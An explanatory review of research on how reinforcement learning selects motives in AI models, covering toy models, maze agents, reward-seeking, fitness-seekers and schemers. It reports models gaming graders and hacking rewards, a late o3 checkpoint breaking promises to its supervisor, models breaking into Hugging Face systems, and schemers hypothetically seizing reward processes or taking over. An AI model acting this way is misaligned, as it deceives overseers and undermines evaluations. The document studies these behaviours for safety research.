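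In Geodesic's simulations, two equally rewarded actions that started with equal probability stayed equal under the exact calculation, but sampled runs drifted towards one or the other. The runs spread further apart when batches were small and steps were large. In the hacking example, some starting points that were safe under the exact calculation occasionally led to hacking after the same amount of training, because the policy sampled a hack early. To be confident of the outcome, a developer therefore needs a better starting point than the exact calculation suggests.

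Language models face a similar limit. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies small language models trained from scratch on games played by an ideal reasoner, so the best decision in every situation is known exactly. It tests whether reinforcement learning makes the models stick too closely to familiar actions, since those usually earn the reward. Training generally moved their decisions towards the best policy, so they switched away from the familiar action more often when switching was better and less often when it was not. But this worked only if a model already tried the right action, and the result depended on how many times that action succeeded during training. The number of successes needed varied with the learning rate, the optimiser and the model's size.

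### Motives that act alike in training

The same formula applies to cognitive patterns. Suppose a model follows pattern *k* with probability *z*ₖ, and the pattern leads to action *a* with probability *P*(*a*|*k*). The pattern's average reward is *R*ₖ = Σₐ *P*(*a*|*k*)*r*ₐ, and the model's is *J* = Σₖ *z*ₖ*R*ₖ. *J* has the same form as before, so the push on pattern *k* is *z*ₖ(*R*ₖ − *J*).

Two patterns that produce the same behaviour in training have the same *R*ₖ, and the more common one increases its lead over the other. Suppose, as in the first example, that the starting shares are 30%, 10% and 60%. Here 30% of a model's decisions come from a wish to help the user, 10% from a wish to please the grader, and 60% from a confused approach that always fails. By the time failures are down to 3%, the wish to help accounts for 91% of decisions. If the first two shares are swapped, the wish to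 please the grader reaches 91% instead. The reward rises in the same way in both cases. Geodesic simulated a similar pair of motives, one of which led to bad behaviour outside training, and could not tell the runs apart by behaviour in training. Only the run that started with more of the good motive produced good behaviour in new situations.

Exact ties in reward between motives may be rare, however. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive might do slightly worse than a sincere one, because a schemer sometimes reveals its motive and loses reward. The sincere motive could then grow even from a small starting share. A motive to satisfy the grader could instead have a slight advantage, especially if training covers many kinds of environments. Starting shares matter most when these differences in reward are small or training is short.

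### Language models built as mixtures

Barzdukas and colleagues tested this on language models in several experiments, the simplest of which was the one with Alice and Bob. When they trained the same mixture on Bob's questions instead of Alice's, training selected Bob, and accuracy on Alice's questions fell to zero. The result also held for larger models. In a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the questions used in training and fell from 44% to zero on the others.

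In another version, the researchers dropped the artificial labels. Alice answered science questions and refused reading-comprehension questions, while Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34% and cut accuracy on science questions from 37% to zero. The effect also appeared without refusals. When each character instead answered the other's questions with the letter after the correct one, accuracy on the questions left out of training fell from 40% to 15%.

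A further experiment comes closer to selecting a cognitive pattern, because the two policies differed in how they reasoned and had no names. One reasoned in English, answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. The other reasoned in Chinese, answered B questions and refused A questions. Training rewarded only correct final answers to B questions, regardless of the language of reasoning. Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% on B questions and from 40% to 95% on A questions, although this stage of training never used A questions. Accuracy on A questions fell from 55% to 11%, as refusals increased along with Chinese reasoning.

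Another experiment imitated a developer who keeps retraining a model on recent tasks so that its training never falls far behind its use. Each question carried a year from 2024 to 2027. The example transcripts came from three policies, which answered questions up to 2024 (80% of transcripts), 2025 (15%) or 2026 (5%) and refused all later ones. Rewarding correct answers for 2025 raised the share of the 2025-cutoff policy to 81%. Rewarding answers for 2026 then raised the share of the 2026-cutoff policy to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions was zero throughout, so retraining on recent years did not remove the tendency to refuse later ones.

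The first of these rounds also contains a tie, because the policies with the 2025 and 2026 cutoffs both answer questions from 2025. The transcripts favoured the 2025 cutoff by 3 to 1. After training, that policy led by at least 4 to 1, since all the other policies together had only 19%. A self-reinforcing lead would produce this result, although the model's shares before training may not have exactly matched those in the transcripts.

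These experiments show that reinforcement learning can select whole policies, including the parts it never rewards. However, the researchers planted the policies in every experiment, and they found it difficult to make the setup more realistic in several ways at once.

### Selection in ordinary language models

Other studies suggest that reinforcement learning often works by selection, even in models that nobody built as mixtures. *Select and Improve* (2026) separates two ways training can raise a model's score on reasoning tasks. The model can use its better strategies more often (selection), or it can get better at carrying out a strategy (improvement). When both were possible, improvement often contributed less than selection, though it was important for success on unfamiliar problems.

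*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines the same distinction inside models. It breaks a model's activations down into a fixed set of features and tracks them through training. The features changed slightly and gradually, and the changes were mostly in late layers and involved formatting. Adjusting these features directly, without reinforcement learning, recovered around 80% of the gain, which suggests that most of the ability was there beforehand.

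In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), Huang, Xu and Li found that several common training methods gradually concentrated models from the Qwen and Phi families on a single strategy, until accuracy suddenly collapsed. They define a strategy as a group of outputs that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. A standard safeguard penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, but they prove that a penalty of fixed strength cannot always prevent the concentration, because a large enough gap in reward will overcome it. Their remedy makes the model try several solution methods during training and prevents any one of them from being favoured. This can preserve strategies that the reward alone would eliminate, and it improved scores by up to 13.4 percentage points.

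The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's state after supervised fine-tuning helped predict its safety behaviour, but that reinforcement learning could still dramatically change how common a behaviour was. Predictions improved when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. The report borrows the *replicator equation* from population genetics, in which a type's share grows at a rate equal to its current share times its advantage. The researchers fitted a single constant for the speed of learning on one training run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

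That is good evidence that simple selection mathematics can describe the training of a real language model. But the 318 runs measured gains in reward, so they don't show what happens to behaviours that the reward ignores. The replicator equation, which the natural gradient also produces, would keep the ratio between two equally rewarded behaviours constant. Researchers have yet to measure whether one behaviour's lead over an equally rewarded one grows by itself in large language models, as it does under the plain softmax gradient.

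### Maze agents with a history

To study how the effects of early training persist, Brown and Young used a setting small enough to try nearly every combination. Their agents moved through randomly generated eight-by-eight mazes, which they saw only as pixels. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other move. The 12 possible goal objects were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings in black, red and blue.

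The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 goals. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second goal, all red or black. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained another 190 agents in pipelines that included a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward, for a total of 298 agents.

For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. A new colour and two new shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which made 276 possible pairs. They tested each agent on each pair 100 times. Agents trained without distractors had never had to choose between two objects, so their training did not directly determine what they would do.

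The agents' choices were still consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores determined how likely the agent was to choose one object over the other. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the higher-scoring object was the preferred one 89.7% of the time, so 24 scores summarized an agent's choices across all 276 pairs fairly well.

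The agents generally preferred shape over colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses. But an agent trained on a red diamond went for red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent that had learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. The researchers found the same effect across the two-stage pipelines when they compared agents whose training histories differed only in the feature being tested.

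An early goal could also interfere with learning a later one. When the goal changed from a red diamond to a red cross, agents' preference for red grew stronger, but they came to value crosses much less than agents trained on the red cross alone. Because they already pursued red objects, they could earn much of the reward without learning anything about crosses. For some pairs of goals like this, performance did not drop when the goal changed. As a result, order mattered when goals shared a feature, and agents often valued crosses much less if they encountered them in the second stage rather than the first. Reversing the order had no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common.

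### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training, without looking at the agent. Their method, called *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. It works as follows:

1. Each object gets a value *v*, which depends on the ten numbers for its colour and shape. A table of weights, *S*, sets how easily each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another.
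2. The values determine the choices. Given objects *a* and *b*, the predicted probability of reaching *a* is exp(*v*ₐ) / (exp(*v*ₐ) + exp(*v*ᵦ) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. To imitate a stage of training, the method adjusts the ten numbers by gradient ascent, in 100 small steps, so that the simulated agent becomes more likely to reach its goal. An extra term keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
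4. The numbers at the end of the first stage become the starting point for the second.
5. An outer loop compares the predicted choices with those of real agents and adjusts *S* and two other settings to reduce the error. All 298 agents share the same 57 fitted values.

Without distractors, the third step has a simple solution. Training raises the goal's value to a fixed target and divides the increase among the goal's features. Suppose the target is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training first on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it next adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.5, diamond at 1 and cross at 0.5. In the opposite order, cross would end at 1 and diamond at 0.5.

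If the goals are a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end at 1 in either order. This simple calculation reproduces the survival of early goals, the weak learning of new features beside familiar ones, and the effect of order only when goals overlap. Brown and Young note that it resembles a classic theory of animal learning, which explains why an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone added later.

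Real features are not equally easy to learn. In the fitted table, cross has a strength of 8.9, plus and ring 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. These strengths match the agents' behaviour, including the exception where red outweighed diamond.

Brown and Young compared the full method with versions that ignored part of the training history, to see how much that history matters. The error in the table is a standard measure of the distance between predicted and observed choices, where zero is perfect. The second column shows the error on training pipelines left out of the fitting. The third shows the error on two-stage pipelines when the method was fitted only on agents trained in one stage.

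| What the prediction uses | Error on held-out pipelines | Error on two-stage pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Both stages, ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Nothing (equal chances) | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions of what an agent will pursue are clearly worse when they ignore the first stage of training, so the agent's latest goal is a poor guide. The order of the stages also has an effect, but ignoring it changes the predictions much less. Order accounts for a small part of the overall variation, though Brown and Young suspect their method does not fully capture its effects.

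The method, when fitted to all the agents, identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs. This fell to 79.0% when the researchers left out the chance of reaching neither object. Predictions from the training history had an error of 0.151, which leaves room for improvement, since scores fitted separately to each agent's observed choices had an error of 0.092. However, those scores required 7,152 fitted values.

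### From mazes to large models

Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm, one type of task and a single random seed for each pipeline. The preference for shape probably reflects the convolutional network and may not carry over to a transformer. Early goals may also have survived so well because the second stage did little to discourage them. An agent that learned to seek blue diamonds and then trained on red crosses without distractors no longer saw blue diamonds, so it never lost reward for preferring them. A language model's later training covers far more situations, so it will reward or punish many early habits directly. The maze result is most relevant to habits that appear only in situations later training doesn't cover.

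*Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda that Brown and Young published in May 2026, sets out the conditions the method must meet to work on language models. The models' behaviour in new situations must have some structure, and a small number of interpretable quantities must capture it. Brown and Young see evidence for both, since language models show fairly consistent preferences, although their behaviour can also depend heavily on context. Researchers must also be able to predict those quantities from the training alone, and the predictions must hold for new kinds of training. Nobody had directly demonstrated either of these in language models when the agenda appeared. Geodesic is equally cautious about its toy models and proposes a direct test. Researchers would fine-tune models to show a harmless habit in varying proportions, such as calling software bugs goblins,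 then measure how much of it survives reinforcement learning that neither rewards nor penalises it. Geodesic has also begun testing whether better-prepared starting models resist misalignment during reinforcement learning.

Large models also differ from the toy models in that they are not trained on one fixed objective. Developers may mix several rewards or alternate reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. A disposition that helps in every phase has a good chance of lasting. If the phases call for conflicting behaviour, a model that cannot distinguish them may keep overwriting what it learned in the previous phase. If it can distinguish them, it may learn separate policies and a way of switching between them, much like the ones that Barzdukas and colleagues planted. An early tendency could then disappear from one kind of task and remain intact in another.

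How quickly the phases alternate should matter too. Long phases give the model time to specialise in each one, while rapid alternation favours mechanisms that work in all of them. This reasoning still needs testing on large models, but it is a reason to be wary of judging a tendency by its average frequency. A habit that appears in 1% of outputs might be a rare accident in every situation, which further training could easily remove, or the model's normal behaviour in a few situations that the training never reaches.

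## Why varied training may favour strategies aimed at the grader

Leading language models do their reinforcement learning in many *environments*, each a set of tasks with its own grader. One grader might run hidden tests on the model's code, another might compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, and a third might be another model that marks essays. A good coding habit doesn't help with essays, but working out what the grader will check can help on all three, so a model that rarely did this at first may come to do it more often. This is the main theoretical reason to expect *reward-seeking*, in which a model chooses actions according to what it believes its grader rewards.

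Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Alexander Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses examples to distinguish them. A well-known boat-racing agent learned to spin in circles to collect points. It was hacking its reward but not seeking reward, because it had no concept of a grader. A coding model might notice that it could pass the tests by hardcoding the expected answers, then decide against it because a grader would probably catch this. That model is seeking reward without hacking. If it decides that the trick would work and uses it, it is doing both.

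### How a cognitive pattern spreads

In the *behavioural selection model*, training selects among cognitive patterns. A pattern gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and its final influence also depends on how likely it was at the start. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes the model's definition of influence as how far a pattern is responsible for the AI's actions, meaning that the actions would have been different without it.

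The model resembles Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts probabilities that were there beforehand. The resemblance is exact if shares follow the replicator equation. Suppose two patterns earn average rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, and *t* is the amount of training. Then

odds after training = odds before training × exp(*t*(*R*₁ − *R*₂))

where the odds are the first pattern's share divided by the second's. If the first pattern starts at 1% and earns 0.1 more than the second, they are equally common when *t* is about 46. If it starts at 0.01%, this takes until *t* is about 92, so a start a hundred times smaller only doubles the wait. Rarity is a much greater handicap under the plain softmax gradient, which gives a rare pattern very small updates.

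The argument about varied training mainly concerns selection through reward, but selection can also happen in other ways. A model that writes some of its own fine-tuning data may pass on a pattern through that data, and developers also select patterns when they choose which checkpoint to release.

### Meinke's toy model

In *Physics of RL* (2026), Meinke uses a toy mathematical model to study when training should produce reward-seeking. An AI can learn to act well without thinking about reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every situation in training. The toy model therefore divides the AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local habits, meaning skills suited to the particular environment.

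Let *p* be the probability that the model uses reward-seeking reasoning, *s* its average reward when it does, and *h* its average reward when it relies on local habits. The difference *s* − *h* is the *skill gap*. Both skills can improve up to the same maximum, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it. A skill's *learnability* is how quickly it improves with use. *Transfer* is how much an update in one environment changes the model in the others.

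These assumptions fit in three equations. The version here is simplified, with *N* environments that are all alike and a maximum reward of 1:

- rate of change of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *T*ₚ*p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *h*)
- rate of change of *s* = *T*ₛ*a*ₛ*p*(1 − *s*)
- rate of change of *h* = *T*ₕ*a*ₕ(1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)

The first line is the policy gradient for a choice between two patterns, multiplied by *T*ₚ. The numbers *a*ₛ and *a*ₕ are the learnabilities. Each *T* measures the boost from training in several environments at once, and equals 1 + (*N* − 1)*c*, where *c* is the fraction of an update that carries over from one environment to another. The value of *c* can differ between *p*, *s* and *h*.

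When training uses a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over local habits in two ways. It may earn more reward from the start, provided that the local habits don't catch up too quickly. Or it may start with no advantage but soon gain one by improving faster.

### What happens as environments multiply

A numerical example shows the effect of adding environments. Suppose reward-seeking always earns the full reward of 1, so *s* never changes. Local habits initially earn 0.5 and have a learnability of 0.05. Reward-seeking starts at 1% of attempts. A tenth of each update to *p* carries over to every other environment, while local habits don't transfer at all, so *T*ₕ = 1.

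Training continues until the local habits also earn the full reward. The two approaches are then equally good, so *p* stops changing. Dividing the first equation by the third and integrating shows that log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − 1/*p* rises by 10*T*ₚ over training, which determines the final value of *p*.

| Environments | *T*ₚ | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 5.9 | 2.4% |
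| 80 | 8.9 | 7.6% |
| 90 | 9.9 | 23% |
| 100 | 10.9 | 99.6% |

The outcome depends on whether reward-seeking becomes common before the local habits catch up. Reward-seeking earns more from the start, but the model rarely tries it, so it grows slowly while the habits improve and its advantage shrinks. With one environment, the habits catch up long before reward-seeking becomes common. With 100 environments, each attempt at reward-seeking also strengthens it in the other 99, while each local habit still has to improve on its own. The outcome also shifts abruptly as environments are added. A developer who went from 50 environments to 80 would see little difference, but going from 80 to 100 would change almost everything.

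The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become common. In this example, it ends up with half the attempts at about 94 environments if it starts at 1%, and at about 996 if it starts at 0.1%. Meinke likewise found that the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of starting probability against number of environments. If that held for real training, a low starting probability would only temporarily protect developers who keep adding environments.

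The result in the example depends on reward-seeking transferring better than the local habits. If both transferred equally well, the final share would be 1.1% however many environments there were. Meinke also simulated environments that differ from one another, with randomly varied starting skills and transfer that depended on how similar the environments were. Reward-seeking still increased with variety, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than the direct skills.

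Meinke warns against taking the model's details seriously, because real attempts do not divide neatly into two kinds and transfer may not be additive. The post proposes testing it on small language models. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward helps, use supervised fine-tuning to make such reasoning more common, and train on each environment alone and then on several together. They could then measure the skill gap and transfer directly, and see whether adding environments lets reward-seeking win from a lower starting level.

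### Objections about cost and definition

One commenter on *Physics of RL* wanted its model to include how hard a skill is to learn. If one general way of reasoning can replace hundreds of local skills, it may be easier to learn than they are, and training might then favour it however rare it is at first. But reward-seeking may depend on the local skills rather than replace them. Knowing that a grader will run hidden tests doesn't help a model that cannot program. If the model has to learn programming anyway, it might do better by learning only that.

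Reasoning about the grader can also reduce reward throughout training, for instance if long answers are penalised. Meinke's claim that reward-seeking always does well in training does not account for such penalties, which could matter a good deal. If the reasoning reduced reward by 0.02 in the example above, training would begin to weaken reward-seeking once the local habits earned more than 0.98. Reward-seeking would then have to become dominant before that point, and it would slowly weaken afterwards for as long as the local habits kept earning more.

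Another commenter praised the idea of learnability but questioned which kind of motive it favours. Thinking about reward might help a model discover good strategies and apply them to other tasks. But a motive tied to one kind of task could also make the best strategies for that task easier to notice and learn. The toy model takes learning speeds as given, so it cannot show which effect is stronger.

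Other commenters asked what counts as reward-seeking. Being useful in many environments is not enough to define it, because arithmetic is too and has nothing to do with graders. A longer exchange was about a hypothetical health assistant rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might tamper with its own reward signal, threaten the user into exercising, or give good advice. Meinke said that a reward-seeker could give good advice, because the model's only distinction is between taking actions that earn reward and thinking about the grading process in order to earn it. The commenter objected that this conflates whether the assistant plans ahead with whether it treats its reward process as something it can change.

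Under Meinke's distinction, reward-seeking is hard to observe because no single action proves it. It also isn't necessarily harmful. Meinke suggests that when no grader is present, a model might choose actions that a good grader would reward, and so behave well.

### Variety when compute is fixed

In Meinke's model, each new environment brings its own updates, so adding environments also adds training. A developer with a limited number of updates has to divide them among the environments. Suppose there are 1,000 updates and, as before, a tenth of each carries over to other environments for reward-seeking and none for local habits. With one environment, both benefit from all 1,000. With 100 environments, each environment gets 10 updates. A local habit benefits from only those 10, while reward-seeking also gets a tenth of the other 990, which brings its total to the equivalent of 109. Both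 develop more slowly in each environment than before, but reward-seeking now gets nearly 11 times as much training as a local habit.

On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and other researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a quantitative account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. The researchers verified it empirically on different training pipelines and models. They aim to find which pressures make a bad trait spread, so that developers can change those pressures.

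Calculus provides a simple way to break down such pressures for plain gradient ascent. Let *q*ᵢ be how often a trait appears in environment *i*, and let *J*ⱼ be the average reward in environment *j*. If training weighs all *N* environments equally and takes a small step of size *ε*, the trait changes by about

Δ*q*ᵢ ≈ (*ε*/*N*) Σⱼ ∇*q*ᵢ · ∇*J*ⱼ

Here ∇ is the list of slopes with respect to the network's weights, and the dot means multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding the results. The term for environment *j* is positive if the weight changes that raise reward there also make the trait more common in environment *i*. For a local coding habit, only the terms from similar coding environments are large, while for a pattern that helps everywhere, nearly all the terms may be positive. Because the sum is divided by *N*, adding unrelated environments shrinks the local habit's total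 but leaves the general pattern's total roughly the same.

The argument that variety favours general strategies still needs its own test. To test it cleanly, researchers could train copies of a model with the same amount of compute, some on few environments and others on many, and compare how much each copy seeks reward. This would require a way to measure reward-seeking.

### Measuring reward-seeking through beliefs

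Some models openly discuss their graders. Researchers asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a training run aimed at capabilities and without safety training, for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Counting a model's remarks about graders would miss cases where it acts on its beliefs about them without mentioning them. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt isn't reliable either, because a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. One model decided to follow the user because it expected graders to reward this, and another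 took the stated grader preference for a trap.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed by *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which is further training on invented articles and papers that treat a chosen claim as true. In some documents, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents that reversed the two preferences.

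Write *f* for the feature in question, here the use of comprehensions. The measurement is

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the other authority does not − rate of *f* when the other authority wants *f* and the grader does not

For example, if the two copies use comprehensions 70% and 40% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

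Reversing the documents removes two other explanations. Training on many documents about comprehensions might lead a model to write more of them regardless of whose preference the documents describe, but this would affect both copies and largely cancel out. A model trained only on the grader's preference might also generalise it to users, so the documents give users the opposite preference.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to flatter. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had independently trained to hack their rewards. The average gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to hack. The other model, based on the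 Chinese model Kimi K2.5, was a weaker hacker and changed much less, which matched Redwood's view of how thoroughly each model had learned to hack.

The flattery test shows that the gap can indicate which authority a model follows. The hacking test is less direct, because a model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, that involves no reasoning about graders. The large increase in the gap suggests that the gpt-oss-120b hacker had learned something more general. The unmodified model already had a gap of 33 points, so the baseline included some reward-seeking.

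### What changed during o3's training

The researchers then measured three features of coding style at several checkpoints from the o3 run: comprehensions, double quotation marks and defensive coding (adding checks against possible errors). The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow during training, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The gaps stayed comparatively flat when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation against one another, with no grader involved. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

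A further experiment on honesty used the *Broken Promises Coding* evaluation, in which a model has to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool but needs that tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks by any means, and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
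|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The percentages show how often the checkpoint broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts each. The late checkpoint broke its promise in close to 87% of cases before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion barely changed this rate, while learning that the grader rewards honesty reduced it to nearly zero. Both sets of documents made the earlier checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they drew attention to promises. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second evaluation, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

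The checkpoint that broke its promise only 9% of the time usually broke it once it had learned that the grader wanted something else. An ordinary honesty test would therefore have made the model look trustworthy or untrustworthy depending on what the model believed about the grader.

These results are good evidence that one run of reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about why. Later checkpoints had more training, but the researchers did not compare runs with more and fewer kinds of environment. The increase could have come from variety, from the length of training, or from a few environments in which thinking about the grader earned especially high reward. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 OpenAI released.

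It is also unclear how long the method will keep working. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the method works only because no developer yet uses it in training and so models have had no reason to discount such documents. The researchers have published their documents, which helps others repeat the experiment, but future models may be pretrained on them.

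### The attempt on Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers released the model openly, with checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, so anyone can study what that stage changed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 during a course in AI safety research, but the effect did not replicate. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the model's answers.) The post appeared on 4 December 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it, but its code, documents and results are public.

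The results may differ because reinforcement learning was shorter or less varied for Olmo 3 than for o3, or because thinking about the grader earned less reward. OpenAI has not published enough about o3's training for outsiders to compare the two models' training environments. In the toy model, either difference could keep reward-seeking below the point where it takes over. A small difference in training could then lead to a large difference in behaviour, and both results could be correct.

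Olmo 3 was also trained differently before reinforcement learning. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often the model mentions that it might be in a test. These mentions were rare in pretraining, at about 1%, and rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning. They collapsed during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They rose again during reinforcement learning, roughly doubling between two versions of the model that differed only by about three more weeks of this stage. Reasoning about graders might have become similarly rare before reinforcement learning began, leaving little of it to reinforce. The later rise shows that a model can become more aware of tests without necessarily doing more to please graders.

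The measurement might have failed. If the documents did not give Olmo 3 firm beliefs about its grader, the gap would be small even in a reward-seeking model. vigji fine-tuned with adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a model, and these may change beliefs less than other kinds of training. Researchers could check by training a copy of Olmo 3 to please graders and measuring its gap in the same way. A large gap in that copy would make the negative result much more convincing.

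Two days after the Olmo post, Meinke wrote that models are now "pretty convergently reward-seeking", meaning that different models tend to become reward-seekers. As evidence, Meinke cited an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Training had presumably never rewarded this, so Meinke thinks the models did it as a new way to get a high score. That is plausible, but a general habit of finishing tasks by any available means could also explain it. Other developers have also seen signs that models are aware of the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Awareness is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, and the Olmo result casts doubt on the idea that every model trained this way becomes a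 reward-seeker.

### Reward-seekers, other fitness-seekers and schemers

Pleasing the grader is one of several motives that would do well under selection. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the name *fitness-seekers* to the wider family of models that pursue something closely tied to their own selection. A good action earns a high score, the score changes the weights, and the new weights affect how the model acts later. A model could care about the score (a reward-seeker), about the change to its weights, or about being the version that developers deploy, and any of these motives would lead it to do well in training. Redwood therefore doubts that reward-seekers have any special advantage over other fitness-seekers, and notes that real models may not fit neatly into one type.

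A schemer may behave exactly like a reward-seeker during training, but its goal lies beyond training. Without a grader, a reward-seeker has nothing definite to aim at, and might carry on with its usual behaviour, cut corners or guess what a grader would have wanted. A schemer has a reason to take advantage of the grader's absence. Fitness-seekers may also have more limited, shorter-term goals than schemers, such as a high score today, which would make them less likely to attempt a takeover. This is far from guaranteed, since a sufficiently capable reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process.

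The selection argument is strongest when it compares fitness-seekers with sincerely helpful models under a flawed grader. A fitness-seeker can earn reward by writing a program that passes its tests without working properly, while a sincere model gives up that reward. With an accurate grader, both can earn the maximum, and the result depends on which motive was more common at first, which leads to faster learning and how well each transfers. Sincere helpfulness may transfer well too, because users' wishes matter in many environments. Developers can also help sincere models keep up under a flawed grader, for example through *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model in training that a particular hack is allowed. Redwood therefore considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will emerge.

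Selecting for reward cannot by itself distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, because both can earn the highest reward. Which one training produces therefore depends on the inductive biases that Hubinger, Belrose and Pope disagree about. More varied training does not obviously settle the question, because both can reason about the grader if an environment rewards it.

Meinke calls reward-seeking a necessary condition for deceptive alignment, which would make it a useful early warning. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of an AI that is meant to promote dumbbells but learns to want dumbbells with arms attached. It might behave well because this leads to more of what it wants, without thinking about reward. Another commenter answered that a model trying to stop training from changing its goals has to reason about what training rewards. A model that only wanted to pass its safety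 tests and reach deployment might not have to. The disagreement is partly about what deceptive alignment means, but it also bears on whether a test for reward-seeking would catch every schemer.

The grader gap can't distinguish the two motives either. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, since both act on their beliefs about the grader. The increase during o3's training is compatible with either motive. Training two copies of a model on documents that instil a different pair of beliefs might distinguish them. One copy could learn that its scores affect which model the developers deploy, and the other that its scores have no later effect. A model that wants high scores for their own sake should try equally hard in both cases, while a schemer would have much less reason to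 try if it believed its scores had no later effect.

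## Steering motives through training data and instructions

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a motive that no developer chose, such as the wish to please a grader. Developers can try to influence which motive it strengthens by changing the model's training data, its instructions, or the behaviour they reward. Much of this research builds on the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves almost everywhere.

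### Narrow training, broad change

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), the models also became more likely to promote anti-human views. This is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misaligned (inclined to act against the intentions or interests of the people it serves) in many unrelated situations.

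In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an OpenAI model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. As expected, its scores on two health benchmarks fell, by 0.35 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its score on general alignment questions also fell, by 0.46, and its compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models fell by 0.27.

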